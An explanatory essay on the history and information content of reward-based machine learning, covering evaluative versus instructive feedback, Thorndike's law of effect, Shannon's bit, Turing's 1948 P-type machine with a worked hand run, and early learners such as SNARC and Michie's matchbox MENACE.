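# Training machines by reward and punishment, and how much information such feedback carries

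## Evaluation, instruction and the measurement of information

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by reward and punishment. The machine does something, receives a signal that rates what it did, and changes so that well-rated behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody shows it what it should have done. DeepMind used the method in its Go-playing programs, and developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) use it too. Alan Turing sketched a machine of this kind in 1948, and in 1950 he wrote that the amount of information the machine receives this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

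"Reward" and "punishment" have technical meanings here and do not imply that a machine feels anything. A reward is a signal after which recent behaviour becomes more likely to recur, and a punishment is one after which it becomes less likely. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot. Its signal is a number that is high if the robot returns to its charging station quickly and lower if it takes longer or arrives with a nearly empty battery.

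### Three replies to one guess

Suppose a program has to name the animal in a photograph, choosing from ten names. The photograph shows a heron, and the program answers "stork".

A teacher could reply with the right name, "heron". This is instructive feedback, or a label, which gives the correct answer whatever the learner did. One label is enough to tell the program the right name for this photograph. "Feedback" is a slightly odd word for it, because the teacher would have said "heron" even if the program had answered "pelican" or had not answered at all.

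Or the teacher could reply "wrong". This is evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the learner's action was but not which action was best. The program can now rule out "stork", which leaves nine names. If it had guessed "heron", the reply "right" would have given it as much information as the label. What the program learns therefore depends on its guess and on the number of possible answers. If there were only two names, "wrong" would identify the correct one, but with ten thousand it would give the program almost no information.

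The teacher could also give a score, say 6.2 for "stork". This feedback is still evaluative, though it can carry more information. If "trout" earned 0.5 on the same photograph, the program has some reason to think that "stork" was closer. But the program can't tell from the score alone whether 6.2 is good. It may be the highest score that any of the ten names would get, or three others may score higher. The program can find out only by trying other names and comparing their scores.

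A learner that receives only evaluations must therefore try alternatives. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for founding the modern field, made this point in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995). Evaluative feedback, he wrote, may report success or failure, a degree of goodness, or whether behaviour has improved and by how much, but it does not include directions for doing better. The learner has to find out how to improve by trying different actions, which the field calls exploration, and comparing the results. A program that receives labels can learn the ten names without guessing, but one that receives only scores and always answers "stork" will learn only about the score for "stork".

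Exploration is risky, since an untried answer may be worse than the familiar one. A shopper who always buys pineapple yoghurt avoids some bad yoghurt but never finds out whether another flavour is better. Systems that learn from labels, at least in the simplest setting, do not have to choose between exploring and keeping to the familiar answer.

### What the critic has to know

Whatever supplies the evaluation is usually called the critic. In the heron example, the critic knew the right answer and withheld it, so its feedback was like a label with most of the content removed. A critic can also evaluate without knowing the right answer, which Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts as one of the method's main strengths. He compares the critic to a film reviewer, who may mark a film down because it falls short of some better film the reviewer has in mind, or may simply dislike it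 without any idea of how it could have been improved.

The critic does not even have to observe the action. In a variant of the photograph task, the program's answer goes to an assistant in another room, who must pick out the matching picture from a pile. The critic sees only which picture comes back, and could reward the program reliably without hearing any answer or knowing the name of any animal in the pile. Barto's own example is bodily movement. Patterns of firing in the brain drive a complicated system of muscles and joints, and an observer can judge the resulting movement without knowing anything about the neural activity behind it. Almost anyone can see that a child has fallen off a bicycle, although nobody could write out the correct firing pattern as a label.

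Reward and punishment carry less information than labels, but they are worth using because many tasks have no labels and people can only judge the outcome.

### Trial and error is not error correction

Much of machine learning works by correcting errors, which Barto argues is different from learning by trial and error. In error correction, an error is the difference between what the system produced and what it should have produced. If a program estimates a length as 7 and the correct label is 4, the estimate is 3 too high, so the error gives both the direction and the size of the correction. Computing it requires the correct answer. A reward can come from the same comparison, for instance if a judge reports "off by 3" without the direction, but it can equally come from a critic who has never seen the correct answer.

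Learning from labels is instructional because the examples include the correct outputs, whereas learning from rewards is selectional, like evolution by natural selection. Selectional learning needs a supply of variants, a test, and some way of keeping the variants that do well. The variants don't have to be random. Barto notes that they can come from a very sophisticated process, as long as nobody fully knows the outcome of the trial beforehand, because otherwise there would be nothing to discover.

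Selection alone would be a kind of search. A reinforcement learner also remembers what it found and associates it with the situation in which it worked, so the next search is shorter or unnecessary. Sutton summarizes this as "You search, and then you associate what you found" in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with him and Barto in Communications of the ACM.

Barto and Sutton found that early researchers often missed the distinction between evaluation and instruction. In the late 1970s, at the University of Massachusetts, they reviewed the early literature to see whether anyone had already explored a proposal by the physiologist Harry Klopf, who thought that single neurons work to obtain something like pleasure and avoid something like pain. Barto reports that, to their surprise, researchers who plainly intended to study trial and error had mostly built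 error-correcting machines. His clearest example is Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who in 1960 compared the training of ADALINE, an early artificial neuron that learned from labels, to a boss looking for a better worker through "trial and error experimentation", although the procedure they described was error correction. Widrow did study trial-and-error learning in 1973, with two colleagues, and called it "learning with a critic".

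Barto's other main example of this confusion is less convincing. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network on a digital computer and trained it by reward. Their next paper, a year later, dealt only with classifying patterns, which does not require rewards. They may have been confused, or they may have built a genuine reinforcement learner and then found classification more interesting. Barto is also writing about the neglect of his own field, and he allows for exceptions, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Still, the ADALINE passage is hard to read as anything but confusion, and the word "error" in "trial and error" surely contributed to it. Barto had already suggested "generate-and-test" as a replacement in 1995, but the term did not catch on.

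Some current systems keep evaluation and instruction separate. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains language-model agents on the replies that follow their actions. A judging model scores each reply +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. The model also classifies whether the reply contains a correction worth extracting. "Thanks, looks good" gives only a reward, while an error message that points to a particular line of code also gives a usable hint.

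### The law of effect

The idea of learning by reward comes from the study of animals. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, timed cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, and in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) he summarized the results as the law of effect. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of an animal's possible responses to a situation, then, other things being equal, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger, and the animal is more likely to repeat the response when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

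Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about or preserve, and an annoying state as one that it commonly avoids and abandons. Both definitions are based only on what the animal does, which helps to explain why his law of effect transfers so easily to machines.

The words "closely follows" matter too. Thorndike imagines four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape promptly from the first box soonest, and would almost certainly never learn to do so from the fourth, because it would do many other things before the door opened and any of them might have opened it. Researchers in machine learning call this difficulty credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many earlier choices deserve the credit or blame for a result.

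By 1932 Thorndike had taken back half of the law, having concluded that punishment does little to weaken a response. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes the experiments that changed his mind. In one experiment, young chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of food and company, and the other two led to thirty seconds of confinement. Reward made the chicks more likely to repeat a choice, but confinement had little effect. People who heard "right" or "wrong" after each response to a long list of words behaved in much the same way.

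Hearst rightly doubts Thorndike's evidence that punishment is weak. Half a minute alone is a mild punishment compared with the reward of a minute of freedom with grain and other chicks. Chicks just released from confinement also often refused to enter any alley, and Thorndike did not count those trials. In the word experiments, as with the heron, the two kinds of feedback also differed in how much information they carried. People who heard "right" knew which response to give next time, while those who heard "wrong" knew only that some other response was correct. Punishment may have looked weak partly because it gave people less information.

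Engineers built machines that learned in roughly this way before they had computers to program. In 1933 Thomas Ross described one that found its way through a simple maze and stored the path in the settings of its switches. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse Theseus, which accounts date from 1950 to 1952, also learned a maze by trial and error. Relays under the floor, rather than in the mouse, recorded the directions that had worked. The feedback in a maze is evaluative, since running into a wall rules out one direction without indicating the right one.

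### Policies, episodes and bits

Thorndike's connections are now called a policy, the learner's rule for choosing actions, which usually gives a probability for each action in each situation. Shown the photograph of the heron, the program might answer "stork" with probability 0.5, "heron" with probability 0.3, and one of the other eight names with probability 0.2. Training by reward shifts these probabilities. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Naming a photograph is an episode with a single choice, whereas a run through a maze or a game of checkers contains many choices and may bring only one reward, at the end.

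Measuring how much less a verdict conveys than a label requires a unit of information. Shannon, who built Theseus, supplied one in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, and measures information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers were equally likely.

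Information is measured with a logarithm because two punched cards ought to hold twice as much as one, although the number of patterns is squared. The logarithm turns the squaring into doubling. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and N relays, which have 2^N possible states between them, store N bits. Choosing one of ten equally likely names conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. This fits with counting yes-or-no questions, since three can separate eight names and four can separate sixteen.

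Usually the possibilities are not equally likely. An outcome of probability p then conveys −log₂ p bits, so that rare outcomes convey more than common ones. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, or in other words the average number of bits gained by learning the outcome of an uncertain event. For an event with two possible outcomes, of probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

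H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a fair coin, p is 0.5 and each side conveys one bit, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.

Now suppose a train runs late one day in ten. News that it is late conveys −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, and news that it is on time conveys −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. A report that the train is late conveys more than twenty times as much information as a report that it is on time, but late trains are so rare that a daily report conveys, on average, less than half as much as a daily coin toss.

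The entropy of an event with two possible outcomes is at most one bit. It equals one bit when the outcomes are equally likely, falls symmetrically as either becomes more likely, and reaches zero when one is certain. Entropy does not depend on what the message is about. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a report about a train carries as many bits as a medical test result with the same odds.

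## How Turing's machines were trained by pleasure and pain signals

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who described the universal computing machine in 1936, spent the academic year 1947–48 on leave from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where he had been designing a computer. According to the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn by experience. He wrote up his work in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", which Jack Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Turing worried that the report was "a bit thin for a year's time off", and Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay". Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, point out that Turing never published it, that it appeared only in 1968, and that the other pioneers of learning machines seem not to have known about it.

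Much of the report concerns what Turing called unorganised machines. Their wiring is largely random, or most of their rules are missing, and a teacher has to organise them through signals from outside. Turing thought an infant's cortex was such a machine. In one of his designs, the teacher would need two extra input wires for every connection in the network, which is unlike how children are taught. Since children's training depends largely on rewards and punishments, he suggested that two inputs might be enough for a whole machine, one for pleasure and one for pain.

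### Character and situation

Turing called any unorganised machine with these two inputs a pleasure-pain system, and described it by its character and its situation. The character is the set of rules the machine currently follows, and the situation is its current place in them. In a board game, the character would be the rulebook and the situation would be the square on which the piece stands. The character and situation, along with any input signals, determine the character and situation at the next moment. We think of the machine as a different machine when its character changes, but as the same machine doing something else when only its situation changes. The character therefore corresponds to what is now called a policy.

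Parts of the machine's character may vary at random. Pleasure tends to fix the character as it is, while pain tends to disrupt it, so that fixed features change or start varying at random again. The teacher sends pain when the machine's behaviour is wrong, pleasure when it is "particularly right", and no signal when it is merely acceptable. Turing hoped that, with a sensible teacher, the character would settle towards the desired one and wrong behaviour would become rare.

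He admitted that this definition was probably too vague to be of much help, and went on to a particular design, the P-type machine.

### The P-type machine

An ordinary Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules. A P-type machine has no tape, and its table is mostly incomplete until training fills it in.

The machine has N situations, numbered from 1 to N. In each one it performs a visible action, sets a memory unit, or does both. From situation s it then moves either to the situation numbered by the remainder when 2s is divided by N, which Turing called alternative 0, or to the one numbered by the remainder when 2s + 1 is divided by N, which is alternative 1. A remainder of zero has to stand for situation N, since there is no situation 0.

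For each situation, the machine's builder chooses what selects the exit, and training cannot change that choice. In some situations the exit depends on a memory unit, a switch that the machine itself sets to 0 or 1. In others it depends on a sense line, an input that the teacher sets to 0 or 1 to communicate "unemotionally", without pleasure or pain. In the rest it depends on an entry in the character table, and only these entries can be learned.

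An entry has five possible values. U means uncertain, T0 and T1 are tentative choices of alternative 0 or 1, and D0 and D1 are definite choices. They change as follows:

- When the machine reaches a situation whose entry is U, it picks 0 or 1 at random and the entry becomes T0 or T1.
- When a pain signal arrives, every T in the table goes back to U.
- When a pleasure signal arrives, every T becomes a D with the same number.

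Turing worked the machine by hand, and suggested writing the T entries in pencil and the D entries in ink.

The machine follows a T0 as strictly as a D0, so a random choice becomes a habit immediately, before the teacher has reacted to it. Pleasure then protects the habit from later pain without making the machine follow it any more strictly. No rule turns a D back into a U, so the effect of a mistaken reward is permanent in the P-type machine, although Turing's general description allowed pain to loosen what had become fixed.

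Both signals also act on every tentative entry at once. If the machine has made eight choices since the last signal and only the eighth was bad, pain erases all eight. This is a crude solution to the credit assignment problem, because it blames every recent choice equally.

### A run by hand

Turing gave an example with five situations, one memory unit (M1) and one sense line (S1). This is his table, with the arithmetic for the exits worked out:

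| Situation | Visible action | Memory | Exit selected by | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | character entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B | set M1 to 1 | character entry | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | | character entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | set M1 to 0 | sense line S1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | | memory unit M1 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the three character entries are all U and the machine starts in situation 3. It performs action B, and the random digit is 0, so the entry for situation 3 becomes T0. Twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the machine moves to situation 1. There it performs action A, and the random digit is 1, so the entry for situation 1 becomes T1. Twice 1 plus 1 is 3, so the machine returns to situation 3.

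From here on nothing is random. The entry for situation 3 sends the machine to 1, and the entry for situation 1 sends it to 3. An onlooker would see the actions B, A, B, A, B, A, B. After the seventh action the teacher sends a pain signal, and both entries go back to U. The whole run looks like this:

| Moment | Situation | Action | Exit | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | U, random digit 0, becomes T0 | 1 |
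| 2 | 1 | A | U, random digit 1, becomes T1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | T0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | T1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | B | T0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | A | T1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | B | T0, followed by pain | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | A | U, random digit 0, becomes T0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | U, random digit 0, becomes T0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | A | S1 is 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | A | S1 is 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | S1 is 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | U, random digit 1, becomes T1 | 2 |
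| 14 | 2 | B | T0 | 4 |

*How AI looks like in 1948?*, a blog post on the report, works through the same example and gets a table that does not quite match the printed one. Its writer wonders whether Turing's text contains typing errors. The run does follow from Turing's printed row of random digits if one skips the first digit.

The pain signal broke the machine's cycle between A and B, but this was not guaranteed. The signal erased both entries, although changing either one would have been enough to break the cycle. Both entries became random again, with a one in four chance that the same two digits would come up and restore the loop. The signal carried no information about what the machine should do instead.

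The machine is also about to enter another loop. Turing's printout stops soon after the fourteenth action, but by then the entry for situation 2 leads to 4 and the entry for situation 3 leads to 2. If S1 stays at 0 and the teacher sends no more signals, the machine will cycle through situations 4, 3 and 2 indefinitely, performing A, B, B. Once every situation the machine visits has an entry and the inputs stay constant, it has a finite number of configurations and no source of chance, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself.

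If the teacher had sent pleasure during the first cycle, the entries for situations 1 and 3 would have become D1 and D0. The machine would then have alternated between B and A forever, because no sense line affects either situation and pain could no longer change their entries.

### Turning a P-type into a universal machine

Turing then tried to turn a largely blank P-type into a universal machine, using only the inputs available to its teacher. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can, given suitable instructions.

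The small machine's memory units were badly suited to this because they were scattered at random through the table. Turing therefore gave a larger machine, with about 1,000 situations, an orderly external memory. It had a ring of 64 squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the machine could move along the ring one square at a time and change the symbol it was on. It also had a main memory of 2³² binary digits, or about 4.3 billion. Half of the squares on the ring held the 32-digit address of one digit in the main memory, which the machine could read or overwrite. The machine also had three ordinary memory units, five sense lines and six further visible actions. Turing conceded that this was a good deal of organisation to have in place before training began.

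Turing did the training on paper, playing both machine and teacher. He began with a long period of continuous pain, which cancelled every tentative entry in the machine's table, so the machine formed no habits and kept moving through the table at random. Meanwhile, he varied three of the sense lines and recorded the visible actions for some thousands of moments. From this record he could work out which situation the machine was in at any time, although he had to give the situations names of his own. In a similar investigation with less punishment, he found which situations the sense lines affected and, with more difficulty, how the memory units were involved.

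At this point he had reconstructed the machine's whole table from its behaviour, but the machine had not yet learned any of the entries. Next he worked out, away from the machine, which of the U entries should be D0 and which should be D1 to make it universal. He then taught it by letting it wander again, sending pain when it made a wrong choice and pleasure when it made a right one. He also recommended pain for irrelevant choices, since otherwise the machine might get stuck in a ring of irrelevant situations.

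The finished machine followed instructions of 128 digits. Each instruction named four places in the main memory, P, Q, R and S. If P held the digit p and Q held the digit q, the machine wrote 1 − pq at R and took its next instruction from S. The result is 0 when p and q are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Every other logical operation on binary digits can be built from this one.

The method worked, but pleasure and pain contributed little to it, because Turing had already written a program and was using the two buttons to enter it into the machine. In the final stage every learnable situation had two exits and the teacher knew which was right, so a signal after each choice carried as much information as a label. The machine did not make full use of that information, because a P-type that receives pain returns its entry to U and chooses at random again, so it repeats the mistake half the time.

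### What Turing had hoped to find

Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like the way anyone would teach a child. It began with mapping the machine's inner workings, and parents don't map a child's brain before teaching. He started to try methods closer to ordinary education, but found the work "altogether too laborious" with pencil and paper.

Turing expected electronic computers to remove the difficulty. A computer could simulate the P-type machine, and it could also do the teaching if the experimenter chose a definite "teaching policy", a rule for when to send pleasure and when to send pain. The simulated machine and the teaching policy would then run together for a long time without help. The experimenter would break in now and then as a kind of "inspector of schools" to check the machine's progress. Developers now train machines in much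 this way, with one program learning and another scoring its attempts.

Turing also hoped to see machines reuse old routines in new ones. If a teacher trained a machine to add, and later to multiply small numbers by repeated addition, the situations that made up the addition routine might serve again in multiplication, so that the second skill would need less teaching than the first. He had a fairly detailed picture of how this could happen, but he could not run experiments large enough to see it. He also suspected that a P-type without the orderly memory might develop complicated habits that work well enough without following a neat rule, like the irregular verbs of a language.

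Copeland and Proudfoot conclude that the experiments did not succeed as a search for teaching policies, because the trainer had to supply considerable intelligence. That seems right, since Turing never found a rule that would let an ignorant or automatic teacher produce a competent pupil. They say the method lacked small adjustments. In later learning machines, each step of training slightly raised or lowered the numerical strengths of connections, so the machine moved smoothly towards the desired behaviour. Copeland and Proudfoot complain that each step of training Turing's neural networks was a "savage all-or-nothing shift", and the complaint also fits the P-type. Each of its entries makes the machine either follow the same choice every time or choose by coin toss, so the machine cannot record that one exit has turned out slightly better than the other over twenty visits.

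Turing thought intelligence requires both discipline and initiative, so even complete success would have given him only half of what he wanted. He considered turning a machine into a universal machine the most extreme form of discipline, and he defined initiative as whatever else intelligence needs.

### The child machine

Two years later Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a human in typed conversation. He estimated that a program able to do this would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers working steadily at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, so he thought a quicker method was desirable.

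Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and therefore easy to program. The first attempt would probably be poor. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design, much as mutations produce new variants in evolution. But the experimenter could work faster than evolution, because someone who knows what causes a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

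Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments, which Turing defined in what is now the standard way, by whether they make the events leading up to them more or less likely to recur. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, with probability in place of the strength of a connection. The P-type machine does not meet this definition. After pain, it is as likely as not to make the same choice again, and pleasure does not make the rewarded choice more frequent but only prevents later pain from undoing it.

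Turing added that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, applies the same point to his 1948 vocabulary, arguing that he used "pleasure" and "pain" tongue-in-cheek in place of duller technical terms, and that a pain signal could be called a "cancellation instruction" without losing anything. This is clearly true of the P-type machine, whose rule for pain is an instruction to rub out the pencil marks.

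Turing reported that he had experimented with one child machine and taught it "a few things", but that his teaching method was "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful". Copeland and Proudfoot take this to be the P-type machine of 1948. Although Turing did not name the machine, and "a few things" would understate universal computation, his regret about the method closely matches the earlier report, and nothing suggests that he had trained a different machine in between.

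Turing no longer expected rewards and punishments to be enough to train a machine, because they carry so little information. But he thought their effects could spread. In a text from about 1951, which Proudfoot quotes, he predicted that a machine would come to treat other conditions as desirable if they had constantly accompanied pleasure, and as undesirable if they had constantly accompanied pain, so its teacher would have less need to punish it.

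### Chance, and a teacher who cannot see inside

Turing's 1950 article also explains why a learning machine should contain a random element. He treated learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and compared two ways of searching. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One could try 51, then 52, and so on, or pick numbers at random until one worked. Random picking requires no record of failed numbers, though it may try the same number twice. Systematic search can waste a lot of time if it begins in a long stretch with no solutions.

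The example favours the systematic method. The only solution is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, whereas random picking would need about 150 tries on average. Turing's argument depends on there being many solutions, which he thought was usual in learning, because a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. Occasionally repeating a failed try then wastes little time. He observed that evolution also searches at random, because nothing could keep track of all the combinations of genes that had already occurred.

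Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that learning changes only those rules that are meant to hold temporarily, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the P-type machine, for example, learning changes only the entries, while the arithmetic that leads from one situation to the next and the effects of pleasure and pain stay fixed.

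Turing also thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing had also worked with full knowledge of the machine in 1948, when he reconstructed its entire table before he began to teach it. This made his training method unorthodox, because it needed a teacher who knew everything about the machine and had already solved the problem. Such a teacher might as well write the program directly.

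Turing also wrote in the article that learned processes do not produce their results with complete certainty, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". Whether or not he meant it this way, the remark amounts to a criticism of the P-type design, because the D entries of 1948 were certain and the machine could not unlearn them.

### Later versions of the P-type

For about fifty years, hardly anyone followed Turing's suggestion to run P-type machines on electronic computers. Rouly found few if any earlier implementations on record, as he reports in *Alife using adaptive, autonomous, and individual agent control*. He built three himself and describes them in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*.

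The first was a simulated mouse in an enclosure with eight corners and four feeding stations, only one of which was active at a time. The mouse could not see, but it could feel its way and follow the smell of food. It had to bring the tip of its nose over the active station to eat. Rouly ran 255 mice that had the sense of smell but no P-type controller, and all of them starved. Then he ran 255 mice with the controller. Most of these failed too, and several did marginally well, but three were still alive after about 20,000 moves, when Rouly ended their runs for lack of time. The group with the controller averaged 2,870 moves.

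Rouly found that the three had learned to stay near the food and not to explore. That is a sensible policy for a hungry mouse with one good station, and it also shows how reward can end exploration once a learner has found something that works.

The trials are good evidence that the controller could learn something, since luck is very unlikely to explain three such long lives. They are weaker evidence that it learns well, because about one mouse in a hundred clearly succeeded. The comparison group could not learn at all, so the trials do not show how a P-type compares with other methods of learning from reward.

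It is also debatable how far these were Turing's machines. Rouly left out the memory units and did not let sense lines select the next situation. He added a library of ready-made behaviours suited to the animal, from which the controller assembled sequences. Instead of having a teacher press a button, he defined pleasure as the reduction of a need such as hunger, and the controller kept a sequence only if it ended in such a reduction. The changes are reasonable, but the library in particular gave the mouse a good deal that a blank P-type would have had to find by trial and error.

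His second version was a physical robot mouse in an enclosure almost a metre across, with a battery charger for food and a P-type controller built into a reconfigurable chip. The third was a maze of simulated insects, some predators and some prey. One run began with thirty insects, each controlled by four P-types that handled separate needs. Rouly reports that both versions worked, but he gives no figures comparable to those for the simulated mice. He also tried passing one generation's stored habits to the next. Animals that inherited habits from successful ones seemed to cope better, though he assessed this only informally.

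Several recent writers classify the P-type machine as reinforcement learning. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) calls Turing's work on it pioneering and says it would now count as research into reinforcement learning, and *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the ideas introduced in the 1948 report. Rouly is more cautious and finds only a qualitative resemblance, partly because a P-type does not map its states onto the world. In most reinforcement learning, the learner's state represents its surroundings, such as the position on a chessboard. A P-type's situation number comes from the machine's own arithmetic, and the surroundings affect it only where a sense line selects the exit.

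The classification is still fair, because a P-type tries things at random, receives feedback that does not include the right answer, and keeps or discards what it tried. However, it cannot gradually come to favour one choice as feedback accumulates.

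## How reward and penalty change the probability of a choice

A machine that stores a probability for each choice can learn more gradually than Turing's P-type, because every result can shift the probability a little and the shifts add up. In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used a simple rule of this kind in their mathematical models of animal learning. Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the rule with an animal that turns left or right on each trial.

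### An average that fades

Let p be the probability that the animal turns right. If it turns right and the trainer rewards it, the rule is

new p = qp + (1 − q),

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the trainer dislikes the right turn, the rule is

new p = qp.

Minsky calls the second operation extinction. Reward moves p a fraction 1 − q of the way towards 1, and extinction moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. With q = 0.9, one reward raises p from 0.5 to 0.55, and a second raises it to 0.595. Extinction would instead lower p from 0.5 to 0.45. After a left turn the effects swap, so reward lowers p.

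The rule amounts to keeping an average of past results. To see this, replace p by c = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (always left) to +1 (always right). Let Z be +1 when a result favours turning right, either because the trainer rewarded a right turn or because the trainer extinguished a left one, and −1 when it favours turning left. Both operations then become

new c = qc + (1 − q)Z.

An animal that starts at c = 0 and goes through this many times ends up with

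c = (1 − q)(Z₁ + qZ₂ + q²Z₃ + …),

where Z₁ is the latest result, Z₂ the one before it, and so on. With q = 0.9 the latest result has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and a result from twenty trials earlier about 0.012. The machine does not have to store any of these results, because c already contains them.

With a small q, the machine learns fast and adapts to changes, but a few lucky results can mislead it. A q close to 1 reduces the effect of luck but slows learning. Minsky admired the compromise in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which gave the newest result a weight of 1/16 at first, halved that weight in stages as experience accumulated, and stopped at 1/256.

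He was less impressed by the general approach. He thought an intelligent learner should often be able to take something definite from an experience, such as a reason to reject a hypothesis, and he expected averaging schemes to survive "mainly by default". He underrated them, since most later methods of learning from reward also work by small statistical adjustments.

Minsky and Dean Edmonds had built such a machine in 1951, when both were graduate students at Princeton. Called SNARC, it was a network of 40 artificial neurons. According to The Scientist, each neuron had a capacitor that stored a record for a few seconds when the neuron relayed a signal, and a potentiometer, like a volume knob, that set its probability of relaying the next one. A reward turned up the knob on every neuron that had fired in the last few seconds, which was a crude way to assign credit. The network learned to guide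 simulated rats, shown as lights, through a maze.

Farley and Clark's 1954 simulation did in software what SNARC did with motors and vacuum tubes. Barto describes its units as behaving much like the pleasure-seeking neurons that Klopf later proposed.

### A machine made of matchboxes

The British computer scientist Donald Michie built a learning machine called MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine) from matchboxes and coloured beads, and first described it in 1961. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) explains that the first player can face 287 essentially different positions, if rotations and reflections are treated as the same. Each position had its own box, and each colour of bead in the box stood for a possible move. To find the machine's move, the operator shook the box for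 the current position and tilted it, and a V-shaped partition at the front caught one bead.

After each game in the machine's first tournament, the operator adjusted every box that the machine had used. If the machine won, the operator added three extra beads of the colour drawn from that box. If it drew the game, the operator added one, and if it lost, the operator removed the bead it had drawn.

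Boxes for the machine's opening move began with four beads of each colour, and boxes for its second, third and fourth moves began with three, two and one. The opening box held twelve beads, since by symmetry there are only three different openings (corner, side and centre). A single result therefore changed the late boxes much more than the early ones:

| Box | Chance of the move before | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
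|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, 3 colours, 4 beads each | 4/12 (33%) | 7/15 (47%) | 5/13 (38%) | 3/11 (27%) |
| Fourth move, 3 colours, 1 bead each | 1/3 (33%) | 4/6 (67%) | 2/4 (50%) | 0/2 (0%) |

Michie wanted this difference because the last moves before a defeat are probably more to blame for it. But a single loss can remove a late move permanently, since the machine can regain beads only of a colour it draws.

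In that first tournament MENACE played a human opponent. Michie plotted its progress as a line that rose three levels for a victory and one for a draw, and fell one for a defeat, so the slope at any point measured how well the machine was playing. He listed the opponent's different replies to MENACE's opening move along the top of the plot. Because these replies varied, MENACE had to learn several families of positions, although far fewer than an unpredictable opponent would have produced.

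Michie then simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, with help from D. J. M. Martin of the computer company Ferranti. The program played about a game a second and stored odds instead of beads. A good result multiplied the odds of each move the learner had made, and a bad result divided them. The multiplier was larger for moves nearer the end of the game. Suppose a move has a probability of 2/5, which is odds of 2 to 3. With a multiplier of 2, a good result changes the odds to 4 to 3 and the probability to 4/7, while a bad result changes the odds to 1 to 3 and the probability to 1/4.

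Michie ran the learner twice against an opponent that moved at random, and it was still making mistakes at the end of both runs. He blamed overly strong reinforcements, saying that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never quite got rid of them. This explanation is plausible, but he had not yet tested it by varying the strength of the reinforcements. When both sides learned, they were playing at near-expert level after a few hundred games.

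A random opponent also gives misleading rewards. Oliver Child, a school student, rebuilt the machine with 304 boxes and then wrote a program to imitate it. He reports in Chalkdust's *Menace* that it still made irrational moves after hundreds of games against random play. The opponent had often failed to block an obvious threat, so the machine won and collected beads for poor moves. The bead rule makes this worse because a win adds three beads and a loss removes only one, so a move that loses three games out of four and wins the fourth keeps its beads on average.

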